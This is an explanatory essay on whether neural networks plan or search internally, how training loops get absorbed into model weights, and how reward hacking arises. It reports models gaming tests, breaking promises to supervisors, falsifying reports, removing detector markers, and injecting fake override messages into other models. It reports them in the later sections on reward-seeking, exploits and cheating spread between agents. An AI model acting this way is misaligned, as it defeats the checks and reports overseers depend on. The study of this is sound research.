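Sandmann and colleagues conclude that learned caution overrides the solution that look-ahead has found. That is plausible, but with steering the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering did more than stop caution from overriding a solution. It may simply make the network more aggressive, which helps with puzzles because the winning move is often a sacrifice. Either way, someone who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions.

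### Competing plans in Sokoban

There is better evidence from Sokoban that a network compares options. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their network learned by reinforcement learning alone, without a built-in model of the game or search procedure.

Their probes could read, for each square, which way the network would push a box from there. They then steered the network with the probes' directions. In levels with a short and a long route, they marked the short route as unused and pointed the first step towards the long one. The network then pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 4% to 32% for random directions of the same size. Steering the agent's own walking route worked in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with 28% to 34% for random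 directions. The levels were handmade, 25 of each type in eight orientations, so the percentages might differ in ordinary play.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how such a network builds its plans, largely by reading its weights. Certain activations mark the direction in which a box will leave each square. The weights extend these markings forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. At an obstacle, the markings turn negative, and the negative values spread back along the path and erase it, so another path can emerge.

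When two paths compete for the same box, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections that do this, and both paths stayed active. Repeatedly erasing the network's memory of its paths lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for erasing the memory in its other channels.

They call the network a mesa-optimizer, and it is probably the best-documented example. Its learned values even differ slightly from the training reward, which included a small penalty for each step. The network has no such penalty, and shorter paths usually win because they connect first. A skeptic could therefore call this process a race between paths more than an evaluation of them. The network also has advantages that an ordinary language model lacks within a single forward pass. It runs the same layers three times before each move, keeps its memory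 between moves, and has a grid of activations that matches the board.

### A language model that picks its rhyme in advance

Language models are harder to study, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), describes a clear case of forward planning. The researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" and "habit", and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led naturally to "green".

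The model had therefore settled on an ending and then written towards it, which is control in Demski's sense. It is less clear whether it also compared the endings, since we would expect two candidate words with different strengths even if the model were simply predicting a likely rhyme. One couplet also doesn't show how often this happens. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt the researchers examined, whereas an explanation based on the weights covers every input.

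### Search in the model's own text

Schultz and colleagues also trained their game model to write out the search itself. They trained it further on search trees written as text, including candidate moves, replies and the resulting values. In a single call, the model lists its best few moves, examines what follows each one, and uses the results to revise its choice. In one position, it first rated a move to d6 highest, but after looking one step further it found the only winning move, a capture on g6. The model played better with larger trees, which suggests that the written search helps, although a longer text also gives the model more computation. Corrupting the values in the tree without changing its length would separate the effect of the search from that of the extra computation.

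Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often do something similar without a fixed format. They propose an approach, check it, drop it and try another. This is an intermediate case because the alternatives are explicit, as in an outer loop, but the model writes and judges them within one call. Much of the selection behind OpenAI's October proofs may have been of this kind.

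A model's written reasoning does not necessarily determine its answer, though. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changed. The answer depended heavily on the reasoning for some tasks and very little for others. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of similar length did not improve accuracy, so the gains came from the content and not just from extra computation. The models were much weaker than today's, but the method still works.

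A later Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), found that a model's written reasoning can also leave out what decided the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. A reader might therefore see several candidates and a reason for choosing one, when the hint had determined the choice.

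The written reasoning is more likely to matter on hard problems. A network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces the next piece of text. If a proof needs thousands of steps that depend on one another, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them again. On an easy question, it can work out the answer in a pass or two and write the explanation afterwards.

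### Where the candidates come from

Even if a model picks the best of several plans, the picking may contribute little. As with a sampling loop, choosing the best of ten supplies at most about 3.3 bits of selection. If a random plan would almost never work but one of the model's ten does, the model did nearly all its optimizing when it proposed the plans. Finding the step that compares them would then explain only a small part of why the model succeeds.

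The chess results support this objection. Schultz and colleagues ran a tree search with no learned knowledge, which treated all moves as equally promising and judged positions by playing random moves from them. With 100 simulations, its estimated rating was 805. The model without a tree search reached 2,923, and adding a tree search with 100 simulations raised this to only 2,988. Almost all of the strength came from what the model had learned about judging moves and positions. AlphaGo Zero is a partial counterexample, since its search added more than 2,000 points, but that search relied on the network to suggest moves and evaluate the resulting positions.

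The objection matters for any plan to make a model safe by finding its internal objective and replacing it. Suppose someone changed a chess engine's goal from winning to keeping as many pawns as possible. The search procedure would still run, but the engine's rules for judging positions and its stored endgames would help little, because people or training had tuned them for winning. The engine would be bad at keeping pawns, at least until it learned new ways to judge positions.

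Some knowledge carries over to new goals. A maze solver can estimate how far it is from any exit by calculating the straight-line distance and ignoring the walls. A model trained on many kinds of tasks may have many such general methods, in which case changing its objective would redirect much more of its ability. The game-playing networks don't show how far this applies to large language models, because none of them learned more than a few games.

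### When to say that a model searches

Someone who claims that a model searches, as opposed to giving the kind of answer that a search would find, should be able to show four things:

1. *The model represents several candidates at once.* Researchers can read at least two incompatible options from the same run, and the same method does much worse on a network with random weights.
2. *Something ranks them.* Raising the internal score of a losing candidate makes the model choose it. Damaging the winner isn't enough, because some other option always becomes more likely.
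3. *The answer depends on the comparison.* Disabling it makes the model worse on ordinary inputs as well as on those chosen to need calculation.
4. *The process works on unfamiliar problems*, where a stored answer is unlikely.

The Sokoban network comes close to meeting all four conditions. Its competing paths are visible, changing them changes its route, and erasing them ruins its play. Bush and colleagues also saw it adapt its plans to levels with extra boxes and with walls that appeared partway through. Leela meets the first condition in part, but researchers haven't yet isolated a step that ranks its lines of play, so it is fair to say that it looks ahead but premature to say that it searches. In the rhyming example, the model chooses a target, but it is still unclear whether it ranks the alternatives.

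Anyone who can see a reasoning model's full text can check the first condition. Checking the second and third requires an experiment on the task in question. One could take a passage where the model rejects a candidate, change the result of the check to a pass, and let the model continue. If the final answer usually switches, the comparison helps determine the answer. If it rarely switches, the model probably reached its answer some other way.

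Cruz notes that these methods can miss effects spread across many components, so failing to find a search inside a model doesn't show that there is none.

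## Checking whether training has moved the loop into the weights

A model may answer well on a single call because it learned from a loop that ran earlier. The chess network in the previous section played without a tree search because it had learned from billions of evaluations by a program that did search. Developers of language models now do something similar on purpose. They run an outer loop, then train the model to produce outputs like the selected ones on the first try.

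### Three ways to absorb a loop

*Expert iteration* trains a model to imitate a search that uses the model. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber named the method in 2017, and AlphaGo Zero used the same idea. Suppose its network gives three moves probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The tree search starts from these probabilities and runs 1,600 simulations, visiting the moves 300, 1,200 and 100 times. Training then shifts the network's probabilities for that position towards the shares of visits, which are 19%, 75% and 6%. The next search starts from better probabilities and finds better moves, which become the next training targets. By the end of training, the network alone played about as well as an older version of AlphaGo that used search.

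Best-of-n selection can train a model in the same way. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a system that needed this because it talks to people aloud. Best-of-n has to finish every candidate before choosing one, so the system could not have started speaking right away. One round of training went like this:

1. A learned scoring model rated each of the language model's turns in real conversations.
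2. For the lowest-rated turns, the language model wrote alternatives.
3. The scoring model rated the alternatives, and the researchers paired the best with the worst.
4. Training made the better member of each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

*BOND* (2024) derives the exact distribution that best-of-n produces and trains the model to match it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one such round can at most make the model as good as best-of-n from the starting model. *Faster WIND* (2024) describes how developers repeat the process from the updated model, which multiplies the gains. After one perfect round of best-of-10, one output from the new model is as good as the best of 10 from the original. After three such rounds, it is as good as the best of 1,000, although each prompt needed only 30 samples.

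Real training falls short of this. *Generative Value Classifier* (2026) compared best-of-n in robot control with a second network trained to produce a high-scoring action in one step. On one task, the second network eventually matched best-of-n's 96% success rate but learned more slowly. On another, none of the second network's settings worked, while best-of-n reached 91%. On a third, the second network peaked at about 30% and then got worse, while best-of-n rose to 40%.

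The third method is reinforcement learning on verified answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical setup, in which the model writes eight answers to each of 128 problems. A verifier gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. If two of the eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, subtracts that average from each answer's reward, which gives +0.75 for the correct answers and −0.25 for the wrong ones before rescaling. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and the updated model then writes the next batch.

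If all eight answers are wrong, they get zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With a 1% chance of success per answer, this happens 92% of the time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal proof that no algorithm in this family can make progress if the starting model never produces a correct answer.

### Whether training adds more than selection

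Yue and colleagues asked whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only makes it succeed more often on problems it could already solve. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples passes the verifier. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models, which had not had reinforcement learning, caught up at tens or hundreds of samples and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

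A model can also reach a correct number by guessing, so the researchers read the reasoning behind answers to the hardest solved problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. At least one answer had sound reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems the base model solved, and for 23 of the 25 the trained model solved. They concluded that the base model's abilities still bound those of the trained models. Training also captured only part of what could be gained by selecting among the base model's answers. With six different algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Learning from the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did raise the whole pass@k curve.

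*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) replies that pass@256 is a poor test, because continued training on problems a model can already solve lowers that score even if the model is learning to solve others. In the study, some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. But a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average would fail all 256 about 77% of the time, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems occasionally. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) also cites ProRL, in which much longer training led to solutions for some problems that extensive sampling had not solved. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering the training problems by difficulty can have a similar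 effect.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so with enough samples the base model could produce nearly anything, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. But if a solution requires 40 correct choices in a row and the base model gets each one right half the time, it solves the problem about once in a trillion attempts, too rarely for a practical sampling loop to find. Training that raises its accuracy on each choice to 90% raises its success rate to 1.5%. The model could learn this from shorter problems, because the base model solves a problem with three such choices one time in eight, often enough for the verifier to reinforce. Selection on easy problems during training can therefore improve the model on hard ones where selection alone would have failed.

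### Getting the same results by sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to match the results of reinforcement learning without any training. Their *power sampling* raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales, which makes likely answers much more likely. The usual method, lowering the *temperature*, instead sharpens the probabilities one piece of text at a time. Suppose a model can write only "ab" (40%), "ba" (30%) or "bb" (30%). Power sampling gives "ab" 61% of the time. The equivalent low temperature gives it 16% of the time, because "b" is the likelier first letter and the method doesn't account for its probability being split between two endings.

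Nobody can calculate these probabilities for all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate them. The model writes a block of text, and the program picks a random point, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides which version to keep based on how probable the model rates each one. It does this ten times per block. Power sampling is therefore an outer loop whose verifier is the model's own probabilities, and it generated almost nine times as much text as ordinary sampling. For one seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results were:

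| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On mathematics, power sampling recovered 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but lowering the temperature alone recovered 67%. The programming result is less surprising given that the reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

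Later work made the method faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that power sampling changes the model's choices mainly at a few uncertain points, and concentrated the rewriting there.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) then tested power sampling on 120 harder problems from AIME, the high-school competition. Reinforcement learning raised a four-billion-parameter model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%, but power sampling gave no consistent improvement over always taking the most probable next piece of text. More of its outputs got stuck repeating text or never reached a final answer. On the easier MATH500 problems, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning, measured against a baseline that already used a fairly low temperature.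 So part of the original result came from comparing power sampling with an unsharpened model.

The same researchers found where the gain came from by running both models side by side. The base model wrote the answer, but the trained model chose the next piece of text wherever their first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, cut accuracy to 4.5%. The timing of such checks seems to matter, as do many ordinary word choices.

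| Correct on at least one attempt out of | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 20.8% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 29.6% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Both combined | 19.0% | 29.7% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

The trained model succeeds about as often in one attempt as the base model does in four with a perfect verifier, which amounts to roughly 2 bits of selection. This advantage shrinks with more attempts and is gone by 256, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But at 256 attempts the combined system beats the trained model by 6.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0), so the trained model's choices include something useful that doesn't show up in its own pass@256. The combined system's lead over the base model at 256 attempts is less certain.

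In these experiments, much of the gain looks like selection absorbed into the weights, but training also taught the models which choice to make at a few important points. Sharpening their existing preferences did not teach them this. The models were small and their training fairly short, so the balance may differ in the largest models.

### Whether the training objective becomes the model's own

Absorbing a loop's results need not mean absorbing its target. Hubinger and colleagues gave an argument for when training would produce a mesa-optimizer. Training has a limited amount of optimization to spend, P bits. It can spend some on building an internal search that contributes x bits to every task, at a cost of f(x), and divide the rest among N kinds of task. Each task then receives

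(P − f(x))/N + x bits.

Suppose training must give up 1,000 bits of task-specific tuning to build each bit of internal search. With 100 kinds of task, each task loses 10 bits of tuning and gains only 1 bit of search, so training does better with stored rules. With 10,000 kinds, each task loses a tenth of a bit and still gains 1, so search is worth building. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. They also expect that a search coded into the surrounding system reduces the benefit of learning one. An outer loop during training could therefore make a mesa-optimizer less likely, unless the loop's results go back into the weights.

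Hubinger and colleagues also give an example of how a model's internal objective could differ from the training objective. An agent learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. It scores equally well whether it aims for doors or for red things, and only a maze with a blue door and other red objects would show which.

Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that people often skip this step and assume that reinforcement learning produces an agent that wants reward. In a method like GRPO, the reward is a number that sets how the weights change. The model doesn't receive it as an input, and training strengthens whatever computation led to it. A trained model could be an adaptation executer, like the organisms in the biology section, with habits that earned reward but no representation of reward. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization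 target* objects that a simple training method can still produce a model that pursues reward. Its example is an agent that learns to switch options after several failures, as it would if it calculated expected reward.

Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had argued that agents would learn about reward too late for it to become their main goal, but language models are trained on text about reward and graders before reinforcement learning begins.

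*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence so far. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as memos and articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task.

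They did this with two saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

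Later versions might simply learn more from the documents, so the researchers also tested conflicts between other authorities over harmless matters of coding style. The models' tendency to follow the grader grew over training, while their preferences among users, OpenAI's leaders and European law changed much less. The method also detected a stronger tendency to follow the grader in a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. That model shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

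This is good evidence that some models represent a grader and act on what they have learned about it. It doesn't show that they value reward for its own sake, since a model could follow a grader to protect some other goal. It also doesn't show that they would choose reward over finishing the task, which is closer to what Turner meant. An earlier Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), gave models a chance to rewrite their reward function, and they did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misbehavior as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like the pursuit of high scores.

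### Foresight that came from the outer loop

An outer training loop can also produce behavior that the inner training would discourage. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this with very simple agents. Each agent repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point in the current round and raised it by one point in the next. The inner training counted only the current round's reward, so the agent should have learned to defect, and without an outer loop it almost always did.

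The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many agents in parallel. It regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes their learning rates. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round and one that always defects averages −0.5, so the outer loop copied the cooperators. No agent took the next round into account. The outer loop selected for reward over many rounds, and because it did so by copying weights, the agents themselves ended up with the cooperative habit.

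In one control experiment, which used a different outer loop, agents cooperated only if the loop looked at more than one round at a time. But in another, which used Q-learning with no outer loop, agents still learned to cooperate in three of five runs. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so a learner can mistake the reward from cooperating last time for a result of the current choice. Moving agents between copies of the environment, so that one agent's sacrifice benefited another, mostly stopped the cooperation.

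The same paper simulated a news recommender that could raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by making users more predictable. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also caused larger changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. Moving the learners around didn't help in this case.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with language models. A forum post, *steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models*, outlines a related test of whether fine-tuned models steer towards later rewards. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) is probably the closest published work. It trained models on the approval of simulated users and found that they learned to manipulate the vulnerable ones, even when these made up only 2% of users. But the training rewarded that manipulation directly,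 whereas in Krueger and colleagues' experiment the inner training discouraged cooperation and only the outer loop favored it.

Developers run outer loops of this kind when they compare training runs and keep the version that scores best. Whether this selects for longer-term behavior in language models is still an open question, and repeating the 2020 test on a small model would be a reasonable first step.

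### Removing the loop and changing the verifier

A first test of whether a behavior has moved into the weights is to call the model once with no selection around it. If the behavior is then about as rare as it was before training, the loop was responsible. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes a case of this kind, in which feedback during use leads a model to pursue an objective with harmful side effects, without any training.

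If the behavior remains, the next step is to change what the model has learned about the verifier, as Højmark and colleagues did. Training the model on the new verifier instead would be a mistake because it would change the weights being tested.

| Behavior without the loop | After a change in what the model has learned about the verifier | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Disappears | Not needed | The loop selected it |
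| Remains | Stays the same | The model absorbed a habit |
| Remains | Follows the new preference | The model represents the verifier and acts on its preferences |

The late version of o3 fits the last row, and the early version falls between the last two rows. Krueger and colleagues' agents would fit the middle row, because they would keep cooperating after the outer loop stopped, at least until further training on immediate reward taught them to defect.

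The first step can mislead if developers trained the model to work inside a loop. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes training a model to do well under best-of-n selection instead of on a single answer. Such a model learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones. It may look less well trained on a single call than it is, because part of what it learned was how to give the loop good candidates.

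The second step depends on the model not recognizing the test. Højmark and colleagues show examples of models that recognized a conflict between a grader and another authority as a test. One of them sided with users because it expected graders to reward that. Such a model looks well behaved because it is following a grader, which is the tendency the test was meant to detect. This is one reason the researchers trained the information into the weights instead of stating it in the prompt.

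## Telling a selected exploit from an intended one

An *exploit* is an output that scores well because of a flaw in the verifier but doesn't do what was wanted, such as a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected answers. Researchers call this behavior *reward hacking*. When an AI system returns an exploit, the model may have tried to cheat, as people tend to conclude, or the outer loop may have drawn hundreds of honest attempts and one accidental exploit, and kept the exploit because it scored best.

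### How a loop makes a rare exploit likely

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a model's outputs contains an exploit, and exploits always get the highest score. Best-of-1,000 then returns an exploit as often as it would find any other output that rare, with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The model almost never cheats, but the system cheats more often than not.

One exploit from such a system is therefore weak evidence about the model. Another model might cheat in 90% of its outputs, and best-of-1,000 would practically always return an exploit from it. Seeing an exploit multiplies the odds that the system contains this second model by only about 1.6. If the exploit came from a single call with no selection, it would multiply them by 900.

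The calculation changes if honest solutions can also pass every test. Suppose 10% of the outputs are such solutions. A thousand samples then contain about 100 honest solutions and one exploit, and a loop that breaks ties at random returns the exploit about 1% of the time. Selection favors exploits mainly on problems where honest attempts fail, which are also the problems where people are most likely to use a large loop.

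*Countdown-Code* (2026) measures hacking as the share of solutions passing the visible tests that are confirmed cheats. It leaves out failed solutions because a model too weak to pass any test would otherwise look honest. That is sensible for comparing models, but it hides the effect of selection. If a model cheats once in 1,000 attempts and only that attempt passes, its hacking rate is 100%. Telling whether the optimization lies in the model or in the selection also requires the cheating rate among all outputs.

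### When more selection makes the result worse

Rare exploits can also make a larger loop worse than a smaller one. Suppose the quality of honest outputs follows a normal distribution, the verifier ranks them perfectly, and an exploit is worth no more than an average output:

| Samples (n) | Chance that the loop returns an exploit | Average true quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
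| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

Quality peaks at around 150 samples. Beyond that, the growing risk of selecting an exploit outweighs the slow gain from better legitimate outputs, although the verifier's score keeps rising.

Researchers call this pattern *over-optimization*, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it carefully. Their verifiers were reward models, which learn from comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. Human judgments are expensive, so a large reward model played the part of the humans, and smaller ones learned from its comparisons. The researchers then selected answers with a small model and graded them with the large one. For best-of-n, the grade followed

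R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the loop causes, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The grade peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that d, which is four times the divergence. If the peak came at 100 samples, it would take about 5 million to lose the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples and then tested it on runs of up to 60,000.

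The fall must come from something other than ordinary noise in the verifier, such as rare outputs that the verifier badly overrates. If a score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing outputs with higher scores still improves average quality, though by less than the scores suggest.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the best number of samples, n, the *hacking threshold*. They state a theorem that the true quality of the selected output has at most one turning point as n grows, however quality varies across outputs. This seems too general. Suppose outputs below the 50th percentile of the verifier's ranking are bad, those from the 50th to the 90th are good, those from the 90th to the 99.9th are exploits, and the top 0.1% are good again. Best-of-3 then returns a good output 61% of the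 time, best-of-50 5% of the time, and best-of-5,000 99% of the time. The theorem does hold if quality changes direction at most once along the verifier's ranking, which is probably the usual case.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how the peak depends on the amount of data used to train the verifier. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted the smallest reward model about as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, the 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise the peak by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that the number of samples worth drawing grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant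 comparisons.

A gentler selection rule reduces the chance of picking an exploit when exploits are rare. In the 1,000-sample example, returning a random one of the top ten cuts that chance from 63% to 10% and raises the average true quality from 1.2 to about 2.4. Khalaf and colleagues study a smoother version called soft best-of-n, which favors high scores without always taking the highest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead adds pessimism to the selection step, without retraining the reward model. A gentler rule would help little if the model cheats in most of its outputs, because all of the top ten would be exploits.

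### Exploits found by search systems

AlphaEvolve's users have encountered many exploits. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes verifiers that check a condition, such as a function never being negative, at only a finite set of points. A function that dips below zero between those points can pass the check and score better than any valid one. The language model need not intend this, because the numerical search inside an evolved program can find such functions just by optimizing the score.

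Other exploits look more deliberate. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that one evolved program defined a new kind of list and changed what its "length" meant, which is unlikely to happen by accident. A separate agent checked each experiment's setup for known loopholes before the experiment started, but exploits remained common. One mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

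The model's part is easiest to see in a logic puzzle from *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. AlphaEvolve had to write a program to question three guards, played by cheap language models, and find the door hiding $110. It soon found a logically perfect strategy, which earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood its convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised this to $94. The model then proposed a prompt injection (text that overrides a model's instructions) to "attack the framework of the simulation itself". Later programs told the guards that a system error had occurred, or that an override had suspended their personalities, and the average rose to $103 and then to the full $110. The model had stated its plan, so this exploit was intended, though the search loop probably still helped by showing which wordings earned more.

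*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which the model wrote an exploit and the search selected it over a genuine solution. OpenAI's Codex agent was writing a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and the tree search program AIDE decided which version to develop further. One version was a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version used a 2,900-line table of answers, obtained by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. AIDE selected the later version, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

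Deliberate exploits like this were rare in SpecBench. More often, agents wrote parts that passed their own tests but failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. More search did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden results. Similarly, some evolved contest programs improved on public scores while getting worse on private ones.

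*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code while a search keeps an archive of the versions. In one experiment, the agent was meant to stop hallucinating its use of tools. One version instead removed the special markers of tool use that the detector relied on, although the agent's instructions forbade changing them. Exploits were more frequent when the agent could see the checking code. Hiding that code should not affect how often exploits arise by accident, so the difference suggests that the model targeted some of the flaws.

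Selecting on a score doesn't always increase cheating. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a loop kept the agents with the best grades. When the researchers tested successive agents on tasks outside the selection benchmark, later agents reward hacked less often. Honest work may have scored higher than cheating on that particular grade.

### Models that cheat without any selection

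Models also cheat in single runs, with no selection among their outputs. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave programming problems to three commercial coding agents and found far more reward hacking on the nine ambiguous problems than on the 145 clear ones. With so few ambiguous problems, the size of the difference is uncertain.

A single short run can also miss the behavior. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory between games and a way to find the hidden solution. Models often took several games to discover the exploit, but after using it once, they almost always used it again.

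### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, fixing the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. Most agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Nobody selected among an agent's attempts.

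These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna from several of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| The same kind of record, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
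| A teammate's cheat, rejected by an AI reviewer in nearly every case | 34% |

The habit of cheating carried over to new tasks. In one experiment, agents solved a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the habit therefore depended on the conversation, and the weights never changed.

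Changing the record changed the prompt, and with it the base distribution of outputs. The same weights produced a 4% cheating rate with one record and 94% with another, so a fixed tendency to cheat can't explain the 94%. Selection among outputs can't explain it either, because nothing discarded these agents' honest attempts.

A system that feeds accepted work back to its agents combines this effect with selection. Suppose each of 16 agents cheats 7% of the time, independently of the others. At least one agent will cheat in 69% of such teams. If an automatic check accepts that cheat and every agent reads the record, nearly all of the others will copy it. The first cheat takes about 4 bits of selection, and the copies take almost none. The amount of cheating would then vary widely between identical teams, as the number of resistant bacteria did between Luria and Delbrück's cultures.

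Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. The record may act as permission, which fits both the effect of the labels and the agents' reasoning, where they often mentioned that a cheat had been accepted. The record may also supply a method, since it contains code that passes an otherwise impossible test. Agents also copied many cheats marked as rejected, so both explanations probably apply.

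How agents respond to a cheat also depends on the model and the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated on one problem, compared with 2% of the rest. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

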